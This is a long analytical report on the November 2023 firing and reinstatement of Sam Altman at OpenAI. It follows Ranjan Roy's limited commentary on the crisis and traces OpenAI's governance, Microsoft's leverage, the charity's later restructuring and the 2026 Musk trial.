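# Ranjan Roy on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman

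## The firing, Altman's return and where Roy commented

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the next five days the board named two interim replacements, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the directors agreed to take Altman back. The crisis tested an unusual arrangement in which the directors of a charity controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the United States. Ranjan Roy, who discusses the week's technology news most Fridays on the Big Technology Podcast, did not appear on the programme during the crisis. He returned on 8 December, sixteen days after the agreement, so he made any comments on the show about the firing after the outcome was known.

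Roy writes Margins, a newsletter about the business of technology, with the software engineer Can Duruk. On its site, Duruk and Roy describe him as a former Bank of America trader and Financial Times business manager who runs a content strategy and newsletter company in New York. He became widely known for a May 2020 article about the delivery company DoorDash. In March 2019, a friend with a takeout-only pizza restaurant had discovered that DoorDash was listing his food without having asked him, according to Gizmodo's *DoorDash ‘Pizza Arbitrage’ Shows the FUBAR Economics of Delivery Apps*. DoorDash was selling the restaurant's $24 pizzas for $16, as Willison (2020) noted in *18th May 2020* when he linked to the article. Roy, who calls himself a "combination trader and startup person" in The Takeout's *How One Restaurant Scammed DoorDash And Made A Tidy Profit*, realized that the friend could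 order his own pizzas through the app at $16, collect $24 for each from DoorDash, and keep the $8. Roy also appears regularly on the podcast, which belongs to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. The Friday show covers very recent news. In *SVB and the Wealth Creation Flywheel*, Roy recalls discussing Silicon Valley Bank there in March 2023, about 15 minutes before news broke that the bank had gone into receivership.

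### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. On the day of the firing, Robison (2023) explained in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that the lab had created a commercial arm to cover the steadily rising cost of training neural networks and hiring people who could do it. From 2019 this arm was a capped-profit company, whose investors could get back only a set multiple of what they had put in. Under a cap of ten times, for example, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that.

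A charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI through its board of directors. The charity owned a management company, which controlled the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Employees and investors held most of OpenAI Global through a holding company, and Microsoft had a minority stake. In an ordinary company, the holders of most of the voting shares can replace the directors, and through them the chief executive, but OpenAI's investors had no such vote. Their lack of a vote mattered more as the company's valuation rose. Robison put it at $29 billion in April 2023, and by the autumn OpenAI was exploring a share sale that would value it at $80 billion to $90 billion.

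OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

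Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, and could also dismiss the chief executive. The board had six members, so the three outside directors needed one insider's vote to reach a majority, and Sutskever gave them his. This would have been harder earlier in the year, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd were also on the board and a majority required five votes out of nine.

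The directors also had an unusual duty: they answered for the charity's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at all economically valuable work) benefits humanity. Toner later said that during the crisis an OpenAI lawyer told her that firing Altman might bring the company down, and that she would be in breach of her fiduciary duties, a director's legal obligations to the organisation, unless she resigned at once. She held that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission", Fortune (2023) reported on 7 December. The lawyer's warning would sound natural in most boardrooms, but it was at least open to argument at OpenAI because the directors' first obligation was to the charity's purpose, not to the survival of the business beneath it.

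### Five days in November

Altman had no visible warning. The week before, he had presided over OpenAI's first developer conference, and on the evening of Wednesday 15 November he went to a conference dinner in San Francisco. Robison reported that the organiser thought he "seemed in good spirits". At noon on Friday 17 November he joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman posted this account on X that night, and Fortune (2023) carried it the next day. Brockman learned from Sutskever in a separate call shortly after Altman's that he was losing his board seat.

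The public statement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had therefore lost confidence in him. The directors gave no example, and what prompted the accusation is still disputed. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said that Brockman would stay on as president. Brockman quit within hours. Three researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also quit.

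By Saturday 18 November the board was discussing Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign but missed the deadline. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, but the board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. He was the company's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman jobs.

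On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or about 97%, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever also signed it and apologised publicly for his part in the firing. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority without him. But if the employees had carried out their threat, the board would have been in charge of a company with almost no staff.

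Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, under what it called an "initial board". It was already Wednesday on the US east coast, so accounts date the announcement to either the 21st or the 22nd. Bergen (2023), in *OpenAI's new board counts Larry Summers among its ranks*, listed the three members as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Summers, the economist and former Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to keep a seat, and he had reportedly played a major role in the negotiations, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

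OpenAI gave the details a week later, on 29 November, when it published messages from Altman and Taylor to the staff. Murati would return as chief technology officer, and Altman wrote that the company had not lost any employees. Taylor, now chair, promised a larger board and a committee to oversee an independent review of the events. On 8 December he said that two lawyers from the law firm WilmerHale would conduct the review.

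### Roy's commentary during the crisis

Kantrowitz did four episodes on the story between the firing and Altman's return. Roy took part in none of them, and he also missed three Friday shows in a row.

| Date (2023) | Guest | Point in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 3 November | Ranjan Roy | Two weeks before the firing |
| Fri 10 November | Ranjan Roy | One week before |
| Fri 17 November | Reed Albergotti, Semafor | Day of the firing |
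| Sat 18 November | Sharon Goldman, VentureBeat | First episode on the firing |
| Sat 18 November | None (Kantrowitz alone) | "The morning after" |
| Mon 20 November | Dan Primack, Axios | Day of the staff letter |
| Wed 22 November | Aaron Levie, Box | Altman's return agreed |
| Fri 24 November | Malcolm Ethridge, CIC Wealth | Two days after the agreement |
| Wed 29 November | A three-person panel | New board's plans published |
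| Fri 1 December | Louise Matsakis | Nine days after the agreement |
| Fri 8 December | Ranjan Roy | Review lawyers named |

Roy's absence began with Albergotti's appearance on 17 November, in an episode that did not cover the firing. Its notes list Xi Jinping's visit to San Francisco, a Microsoft product event and Google's unreleased Gemini model among the week's topics, but not Altman's job. The news broke that afternoon. Kantrowitz then brought in Goldman for Big Technology Podcast's *Emergency Podcast* (2023), which is dated 18 November, although according to its notes OpenAI fired Altman "today". Later on the 18th, Kantrowitz (2023) recorded *What We Know About Sam Altman's Ouster, The Morning After* alone, going over how and why the firing might have happened.

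Listeners might have expected to hear Roy on some of the topics that followed. In Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman To Microsoft, OpenAI In Flux* (2023), Kantrowitz and Primack, Roy's fellow guest on the bank collapse in March, discussed how the board's structure had made the firing possible. Kantrowitz's conversation with Levie in Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI. Now What?* (2023) included whether Altman's return was good for the field, whether people should worry about AI safety, and "how Sam let this happen". In the Friday slot on 24 November, Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI's 'Worrying' Q-Star Breakthrough, Google's Culture Problem, Crypto After CZ & SBF* (2023), Ethridge and Kantrowitz discussed whether Altman was in danger of a second firing, along with Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning that the press had just revealed. Episode notes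 don't show who argued what, but none of the opinions can be Roy's.

He also doesn't appear to have written about the crisis in Margins, based on the surviving listings. *Margins by Ranjan Roy and Can Duruk*, an entry in the newsletter catalogue Reletter, lists his post on Silicon Valley Bank, from eight months before the firing, as the newest issue. Reletter is a third party and could have missed an issue, but the entry dates from long enough afterwards that a run of later posts would probably have shown up. Brief searches for posts on X and comments to the press also found nothing by him from these weeks, though this is weaker evidence because a brief search could easily miss a short post.

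Roy's closest earlier writing on the subject is a Margins post from November 2020, three years before the crisis, about DoorDash's plan to go public. He complained there about "supervoting" stock, which gives a founder many votes per share. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, owned 41.6% of a class that carried 20 votes per share. Some people had blamed such stock for the downfall of the office-rental company WeWork under Adam Neumann, and Roy thought investors had learned nothing from it. He also looked back to the accounting frauds at Enron and MCI WorldCom, where he thought managers, directors and auditors "all failed together". His complaint about DoorDash doesn't imply that he favours boards that stand up to founders, because OpenAI was set up very differently. Xu's stock gave him outsized power over shareholder votes, while Altman had one vote in six on a board that shareholders had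 no power over.

One item by Roy survives from the period between the firing and his return to the podcast. On 6 December Google announced Gemini, its answer to OpenAI's GPT-4, and Kantrowitz (2023), in *The Panel Reacts*, collected responses from technologists, journalists and analysts for his newsletter, also called Big Technology. Roy called the release "a big deal". He wrote that Google's tools for outside developers had been fragmented and awkward, and asked how many readers could even name the company's previous language models. In his view, Gemini gave Google a good-enough model that handled images as well as text, and its cloud customers could build on it where their data already sat, with security arrangements they already trusted. He therefore thought it was wrong to focus on how its power compared with GPT-4's. He expected that "these models are going to be commoditized for most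 business operations", and that the best one would be the easiest to build on.

This view is about OpenAI's market, and it is fairly discouraging for a company whose main asset was then having the strongest model. Roy did not mention Altman, the board or the charity in it. He returned to the Friday slot two days later, when there was more to discuss than in November because Toner had begun to defend the firing in public.

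## The board's reasons and its power over Altman

On 3 November 2023, two weeks before the firing, Roy and Kantrowitz discussed a "rebellion against AI doomers", meaning a backlash against people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and why OpenAI was "more vulnerable than many think". The episode notes for Big Technology Podcast's *SBF Convicted, OpenAI Is Vulnerable, Ozempic Effect Gone Overboard* (2023) list both topics, but no recording or transcript has turned up to show what Roy argued. Kantrowitz had made the vulnerability argument in print that day in *OpenAI Is A Lot More Vulnerable Than You Think* (2023), citing fierce competition, a growing open-source movement and the pressure to keep producing hits in an unpredictable field. These are commercial dangers, whereas the crisis that nearly emptied the company later that month began with its own directors.

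Commentators on the firing often conflated three questions: whether the board had good reason to act, whether safety was that reason, and whether a charity's board could hold Altman to account at all. Roy's only known comments on the crisis, from May 2026, address only the third. He agreed that OpenAI's structure had remained unstable, but thought Altman was firmly in control anyway.

### The candour charge

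The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Toner gave several in May 2024, in her first long interview after OpenAI's inquiry closed. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to Toner, he had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern, so for a long time they did nothing, but after years of this all four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

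Complaints like these mattered more on this board than they would have on others. The outside directors had jobs elsewhere and depended on OpenAI's managers for most of what they knew about the company. If they couldn't rely on the chief executive's account, they couldn't judge whether the company was serving the charity's mission.

Toner was defending her own decision, but Sutskever's later testimony supports her, even though he had apologised for his part in the firing. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo before the firing. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and much of the material came from Murati. This makes it hard to argue that the directors invented the candour charge afterwards to cover some other motive.

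People familiar with the board's thinking told Time in December 2023 that other senior leaders had also approached the directors with doubts about Altman. This was partly why the directors misjudged how the executive team would react and how much anger there would be inside the company. In March 2024 The New York Times named Murati as one of the executives who had raised concerns. She replied that she had given directors feedback about Altman only when they asked, and that he had already heard it from her.

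Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, has a plausible explanation for the missing examples. He said in Offline's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* that "it wasn't one thing" but an "accumulation of small details", which left people feeling that Altman told contradictory stories to different groups. Such a charge is hard to prove in a press release and hard for the accused to rebut. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi summed up the 18,000-word article's bearing on Altman's trustworthiness as "No trust."

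Messages between Altman and Murati from Sunday 19 November 2023 came out at the trial of Musk's suit. Roy and Kantrowitz read them aloud on the Friday show of 8 May 2026, transcribed as StationLM's *The Unlikely Anthropic & SpaceX Marriage, OpenAI Trial Revelations* (2026), with Roy taking Murati's part. Murati, then interim chief executive, was relaying the directors' position. She told Altman that things were going "directionally very bad". He said he was still willing to walk away if that would help and asked to come in and talk, but the directors refused. Murati wrote that they had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". Altman asked why, then, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She then told him that they wanted a new chief executive that night and had picked a "rando Twitch guy", meaning Emmett Shear.

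The exchange shows that the directors had reasons and would explain them in private, which counts against the idea that they had acted on a whim, though the messages don't include the reasons. It also shows how erratic the directors looked to Altman, who had heard for two days that they might take him back.

### The inquiry and the new board

A review by the law firm WilmerHale was supposed to settle the matter. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. They also criticised the directors for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

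WilmerHale found that the board was entitled to fire Altman but not obliged to, so the review did not go as far as clearing him, though people often say it did. The loss of trust is also close to what Toner described two months later. The announcement included no finding on whether Altman had misled anyone.

Outsiders can't check the findings either. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the review was kept out of writing and that the public got only an 800-word press release. He contrasted this with the investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. He said the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. The lawyers also reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

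In the same announcement, OpenAI added three new directors to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also rejoined the board, less than four months after it had fired him, and so regained a vote on who should run the company.

Roy was on the podcast that same day. The notes for Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI’s Turmoil Rolls On, Apple Under Siege, Bitcoin Hits $70,000* (2024) list Murati's part in the ouster and the question "Where's Ilya Sutskever?", but not the review, probably because he and Kantrowitz recorded before the news came out. Altman had come up on the show twice that winter. The first topic of Big Technology Podcast's *AI Scandals Rock Newsrooms, Uber’s Road to Profitability, NVIDIA’s Underappreciated Weakness*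 (2023), dated 15 December, was Kantrowitz's meeting with Altman. On 9 February 2024, the two hosts discussed Altman's reported plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips. No record of what Roy said about Altman in these three episodes has surfaced.

### Did fear of AI drive the firing?

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in OpenAI, argued soon after the firing that the directors had misapplied effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Khosla thought a misplaced fear of existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, had led the directors to endanger a technology with enormous benefits.

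Khosla is right only if the directors had such fears and fired Altman because of them. Some of them plausibly had the fears. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and Toner was prepared to see the company destroyed if the mission required it. The evidence that these fears led to the firing is much weaker. Shear, whom the old board had chosen, wrote on X that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, working for the new board, found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's own public case was mostly about honesty. Shear, WilmerHale and Toner had little reason to protect one another, so their agreement is strong evidence.

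If Toner is right that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, then safety was one of the subjects on which he wasn't candid. This is different from the claim that the directors fired him to slow the technology down, because even a director who thought AI posed no special danger could object to a false report about the company's precautions. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman.

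By then, some of OpenAI's own researchers were openly worried. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, both left in mid-May 2024. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had been putting new products ahead of safety. His complaint makes it harder to dismiss such fears as a pet concern of a few outside directors, as Khosla tends to do, but it isn't evidence of why the board had acted six months earlier.

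Roy and Kantrowitz discussed the departures on 24 May 2024 in Big Technology Podcast's *Google’s Crazy AI Overviews, OpenAI’s Superalignment Drama, NVIDIA’s Unstoppable Run*. The episode notes include the question "Is there immediate AI safety risk or did the team leave because there isn't?" On the second, sceptical reading, dangerous systems were still far off, so a team set up to control them would have had little to do and would have struggled to get resources. It is unknown which answer Roy preferred. The episode came out four days before Toner's interview, so he could not have been responding to it.

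### Could the board hold Altman to account?

Roy's views on this come from the conversation that followed the reading of the text messages in May 2026. The transcript has no speaker labels, so this report infers who is speaking from the order of the turns and from places where one host refers back to something the other said. Kantrowitz recalled that when the crisis "seemed to wrap up", he and Roy had agreed that the drama inside OpenAI was nowhere near over and that its structure still made it prone to instability. Roy agreed, saying "I think we've said this." He added that the internal drama had "not gotten any less" and mentioned a recent round of departures. He found it amazing that Altman, after such an ordeal, "appears to be firmly in control right now".

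On this evidence Roy hadn't changed his mind, though the only record of his earlier view is Kantrowitz's memory of it two and a half years later. That view was also a fairly safe forecast, since almost any resignation, lawsuit or reorganisation would have confirmed that OpenAI's drama wasn't over, and the company has had plenty of all three. Roy's remark about Altman's control is more informative, because Altman came out stronger from an unstable structure that might have been expected to put the chief executive at risk.

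Few observers were sure of that at the time. About ten days after the firing, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* raised the possibility that the new board and the promised investigation would turn out badly for Altman. Neither did, and the investigation ended with Altman back on the board.

Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued soon after the crisis that the directors had made the right decision, even if they had worked badly together. She took their defeat as a sign that profit would prevail over ethics whenever the two conflicted. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* reached a similar conclusion, calling the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism".

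The later evidence supports Skeet's view of the decision itself. Sutskever's memo and Toner's examples give the charge that Altman wasn't candid the substance it lacked in November 2023, although WilmerHale's criticism of the rushed process is fair. Her conclusion about profit needs qualifying. The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't run the company without the staff who threatened to follow him out. Money was part of the staff's motive, since employees held shares, but the board had also given them no reason to take its side. If it had published its evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of them. Roy's remarks fit Skeet's account of who won, but he didn't say whether he shared her regret.

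Musk tried to hold Altman to account in court, in a trial that began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had given about $38 million of OpenAI's earliest funding, and that he accused Altman and Brockman of swindling him and betraying the charity's founding mission. He sought more than $130 billion for the nonprofit, not himself, and asked the judge to unwind the for-profit conversion and remove both men from their roles. The Wall Street Journal podcast The Journal recalled that he had compared OpenAI to a group that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest and then becomes a lumber company. OpenAI's lawyer answered that "the only person who claims to have heard these promises is Mr. Musk himself".

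Roy doubted Musk's motives and asked Kantrowitz whether Musk was really suing "for the good of humanity" and to keep nonprofit structures intact. Kantrowitz thought Musk felt betrayed over the money he had donated, which Kantrowitz put at about $30 million. Roy disagreed, saying, "I don't think $30 million is significant to him at all." He called the suit "strategic" and connected it with the race to go public among Musk's company SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Musk's dislike of Altman also played a part. This reading is reasonable, since Musk owned a competing AI company. But a self-interested donor can still have a valid complaint, and Roy gave no opinion on whether the charity had been wronged.

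Altman's honesty came up again at the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked him on the stand whether he was trustworthy, Altman said, "I think so. I would like to believe so," according to the New York Times podcast The Daily. The University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* described the diaries, Slack threads and personnel memos that came out as an "unflattering portrait of OpenAI's governance".

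The court nevertheless ruled against Musk after three weeks of proceedings, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. By 21 May, when Amanpour and Company's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) appeared, people were talking about OpenAI going public very soon. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over the charity's mission, not the firing, so the ruling did not decide whether the board had been right in 2023. Altman had now kept his job despite the lawsuit and his directors' earlier vote to fire him.

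## Microsoft's leverage and the restructuring of OpenAI

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it did more than any other outsider to bring Altman back. It was OpenAI's largest investor, having committed about $13 billion since 2019. The nonprofit board still fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, and gave Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, almost no notice of the announcement. Nadella could nevertheless make it very hard for the directors to stand by their decision.

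### How Microsoft put pressure on the board

Much of the $13 billion had not yet reached OpenAI. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that a large part of it was credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI trained its models and ran ChatGPT on Azure. If the directors fell out with Microsoft, OpenAI would risk losing both future payments and the computing power it relied on.

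Microsoft could survive a collapse at OpenAI because its licence to OpenAI's technology let it keep using and developing the models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher on 20 November that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, and the nonprofit board decided when OpenAI had reached that point. This gave the directors long-term leverage over Microsoft but did not help them that weekend.

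Nadella then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead what he called "a new advanced AI research team". In their letter to the board, the staff said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow the two men, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said publicly that it would match their pay. This made the staff's threat to resign more credible. Employees who quit before the offer would have lost their salaries and probably the chance to sell their shares in the planned sale, but now they could expect to do similar work under the same boss, on the same computers.

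The offer also weakened the directors' best argument for holding out, which was Toner's point that even ruining the company might be consistent with the mission. If the staff moved to Microsoft, the work would continue at a company where no charity had any say. *Sam Altman To Microsoft*, published in Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology on the morning of 20 November, made much the same point from Microsoft's side, calling it a big win that Altman would report to Nadella "without a non-profit arm telling him what to do".

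It is less clear how many employees would have left. Business Insider later reported that many did not want to work at Microsoft. Big Technology quoted Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, who expected that it would "take a while to re-train" the models there. But the directors could not test the threat to leave without risking the whole company, so it worked even if it was partly a bluff.

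The messages between Altman and Murati, then interim chief executive, that Roy and Kantrowitz read aloud in May 2026 show how closely Nadella was following the negotiations. In the StationLM transcript, Altman tells Murati that "Satya and others" are anxious and that Microsoft is pressing for an update. When he learns that the directors want a replacement for her that night, he asks whether he can tell Nadella or whether she should bring him in. She replies that she is trying to add Nadella, whose company had invested in OpenAI but had no board seat.

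On 29 November OpenAI said that Microsoft would have a modest formal role, with an observer on the new board who could attend meetings and see confidential information but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators in Europe and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said the seat was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. That was probably true, and Microsoft's influence had never depended on having a seat.

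Roy and Kantrowitz considered whether OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft was an underrated strength a week before the firing, according to their episode notes for 10 November 2023. Roy's answer is not known. The crisis suggests that this closeness helped Altman and the staff by giving them somewhere to go, but weakened the nonprofit board, whose power to fire the chief executive mattered much less once Microsoft could hire him and everyone else.

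### The plan to end nonprofit control

The new board soon began reconsidering the structure that had made the firing possible. The directors argued publicly that OpenAI's mission would need far more capital than donations could provide, according to Capitalisn't, a podcast on the economics of capitalism. In September 2024 Reuters reported a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. OpenAI published its own version of the plan on 27 December, in which the corporation would run the business and the charity would receive shares in it and fund causes such as health care, education and science.

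When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the terms let investors ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. The following spring, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. These clauses gave investors leverage they had lacked in 2023. They still couldn't vote the directors out, but OpenAI could now lose a great deal of money if the directors kept the old structure.

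Roy discussed the first of these deals with Kantrowitz. The notes for the Big Technology Podcast episode *OpenAI’s $6.6 Billion Fundraise, Meta’s Quiet Election, Imaginary AI Friends* list the refund clause, the prospect of a stock market listing and "What's next for OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft?" They do not show what he thought of the plan to end the charity's control.

Charity lawyers had a different concern, which was how much the control was worth and who would bargain for it. Under the law, a charity that sells something valuable should get a fair price in an arm's-length deal, where buyer and seller each look after their own interests. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed with 80,000 Hours how this deal could count as arm's-length. They also discussed how to value the charity's stake when it included both a claim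 on profits and control of the company, and why the charity needed a steady supply of cash, not just shares it might not be able to sell for years. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, but the bid made a low valuation harder to defend.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could intervene because state attorneys general oversee the use of charitable assets. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees sent them an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging them to stop the conversion. On 5 May OpenAI said that, after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general, it had decided to leave the charity in control. The commercial arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and the limits on investors' returns would be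 removed.

Critics were wary of calling this a victory. Chan Loui returned to discuss the new plan in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*. An article on the programme's reading list argued that the charity would keep only "nominal control". The objection was sensible, because the right to appoint directors does little if those directors put investors first. Roy's view of the reversal is unknown.

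### What the charity kept and what it gave up

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI announced it separately, in what TBPN (2025), a daily technology show, called "dueling blog posts". According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company.

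| | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Charity | Public benefit corporation, independent of the charity | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Charity's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value to be decided | About 26%, and a warrant for more shares |

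The Foundation's warrant gives it additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This partly makes up for the loss of its old claim to everything above the caps, which could have been most of the value if OpenAI had become as rich as its founders imagined. Leaving the warrant aside, the Foundation now gets about 26 cents of each additional dollar of shareholder value, however large the company grows. It is better off under the new terms if OpenAI is only moderately successful, since profits might never have exceeded the caps, but worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

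OpenAI described the result as a nonprofit "which governs a public benefit corporation". The attorneys general obtained commitments to support the nonprofit's governing role. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and can observe the corporation's board meetings, but he is not a director of the corporation. OpenAI also had to give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

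The main weakness was that, when the conversion took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Anyone who wanted the Foundation to remove the corporation's directors would therefore have had to persuade largely the same people to remove themselves. OpenAI had a year to add a second director who served only the Foundation.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the December 2024 plan, thought the outcome was a bad deal compared with what the public originally had, a company under the exclusive control of a charity. But he thought it was much better than the December plan, because the safety commitments were legally binding and the attorneys general could monitor them. He also warned that the committee's powers would matter only if it used them, and wanted it to have its own staff. His warning seems right, because the nonprofit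 board had ample powers in 2023 and still could not sustain its decision to fire Altman. Even with the right to stop a release, the committee might not withstand pressure from staff and investors who wanted it.

Microsoft did well in the same negotiations. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and included models developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. This requirement took an important power from the charity, whose board could have ended Microsoft's access to later technology under the old agreement by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, though Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts.

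### Roy on the conversion

Roy and Kantrowitz opened their next Friday show with the conversion. The episode notes list 14 topics, starting with the conversion and "Why this is big news", followed by Nadella's "wise OpenAI maneuver", Microsoft's wish to have every AI model on Azure, and the companies' negotiations. Without a transcript, we can't tell which of the two men thought the manoeuvre was wise, or whether they agreed. The timestamps show they spent just under six minutes on the conversion and its importance, then about seven on Nadella and Azure. The list doesn't include the attorneys general, the safety committee or what the charity had given up.

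The notes on a later part of the episode include the claim that "OpenAI has become Facebook, kinda" and mention OpenAI employees' objections to becoming "engagement farmers", people who design products to hold users' attention for as long as possible. The notes don't attribute the comparison to either host, but Roy has expressed a related suspicion. In the May 2026 StationLM transcript, he recalled his theory about Pulse, an OpenAI product that worked overnight to prepare a morning update for each user. He thought "nudging people towards greater levels of consumption" was going to be part of the business. He meant consumption of computing, which customers pay for, whereas Facebook sells its users' attention to advertisers. In both cases, the company makes more money when people use its product more than they need to, which is an awkward incentive for a corporation whose charter names a public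 purpose.

### The trial emails and the revised deal

By May 2026 Roy was working in enterprise AI and had become more sceptical of the industry's big announcements. He told Kantrowitz on 8 May that giant computing deals, including Oracle's with OpenAI, felt "as much signaling as reality". As an example, he said that Stargate, the data centre project OpenAI had announced with Oracle and SoftBank at the start of 2025, seemed to be "kind of fizzling". Roy did not mention OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, but his doubts apply to it too, because it depends on OpenAI's future ability to pay.

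The two hosts also discussed 2018 emails, made public at the Musk trial, in which Microsoft executives debated whether to fund OpenAI. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead. Scott was "highly skeptical" that artificial general intelligence was close, and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of AI chips. But he also saw a public relations risk in refusing, because OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left, and another executive described much the same worst case.

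"Everything is comms in the end," one of the hosts says in the StationLM transcript. The speaker was almost certainly Roy, who joked twice more in the episode about his habit of explaining business decisions in terms of communications. He was delighted that executives considering an investment that would reach billions of dollars were "just worried about how they look".

He had a point about the emails, but they don't explain the investment well. Nadella and Scott had raised serious doubts about what Microsoft would get for its money, and Microsoft did not invest until the following year. An email from June 2019, made public in the US government's competition case against Google, gives a stronger motive. Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in AI, and Nadella forwarded the message to his finance chief as the reason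 he wanted to do the deal. Microsoft may have kept talking to OpenAI in 2018 to avoid embarrassment, but it seems to have invested the first $1 billion because it feared Google.

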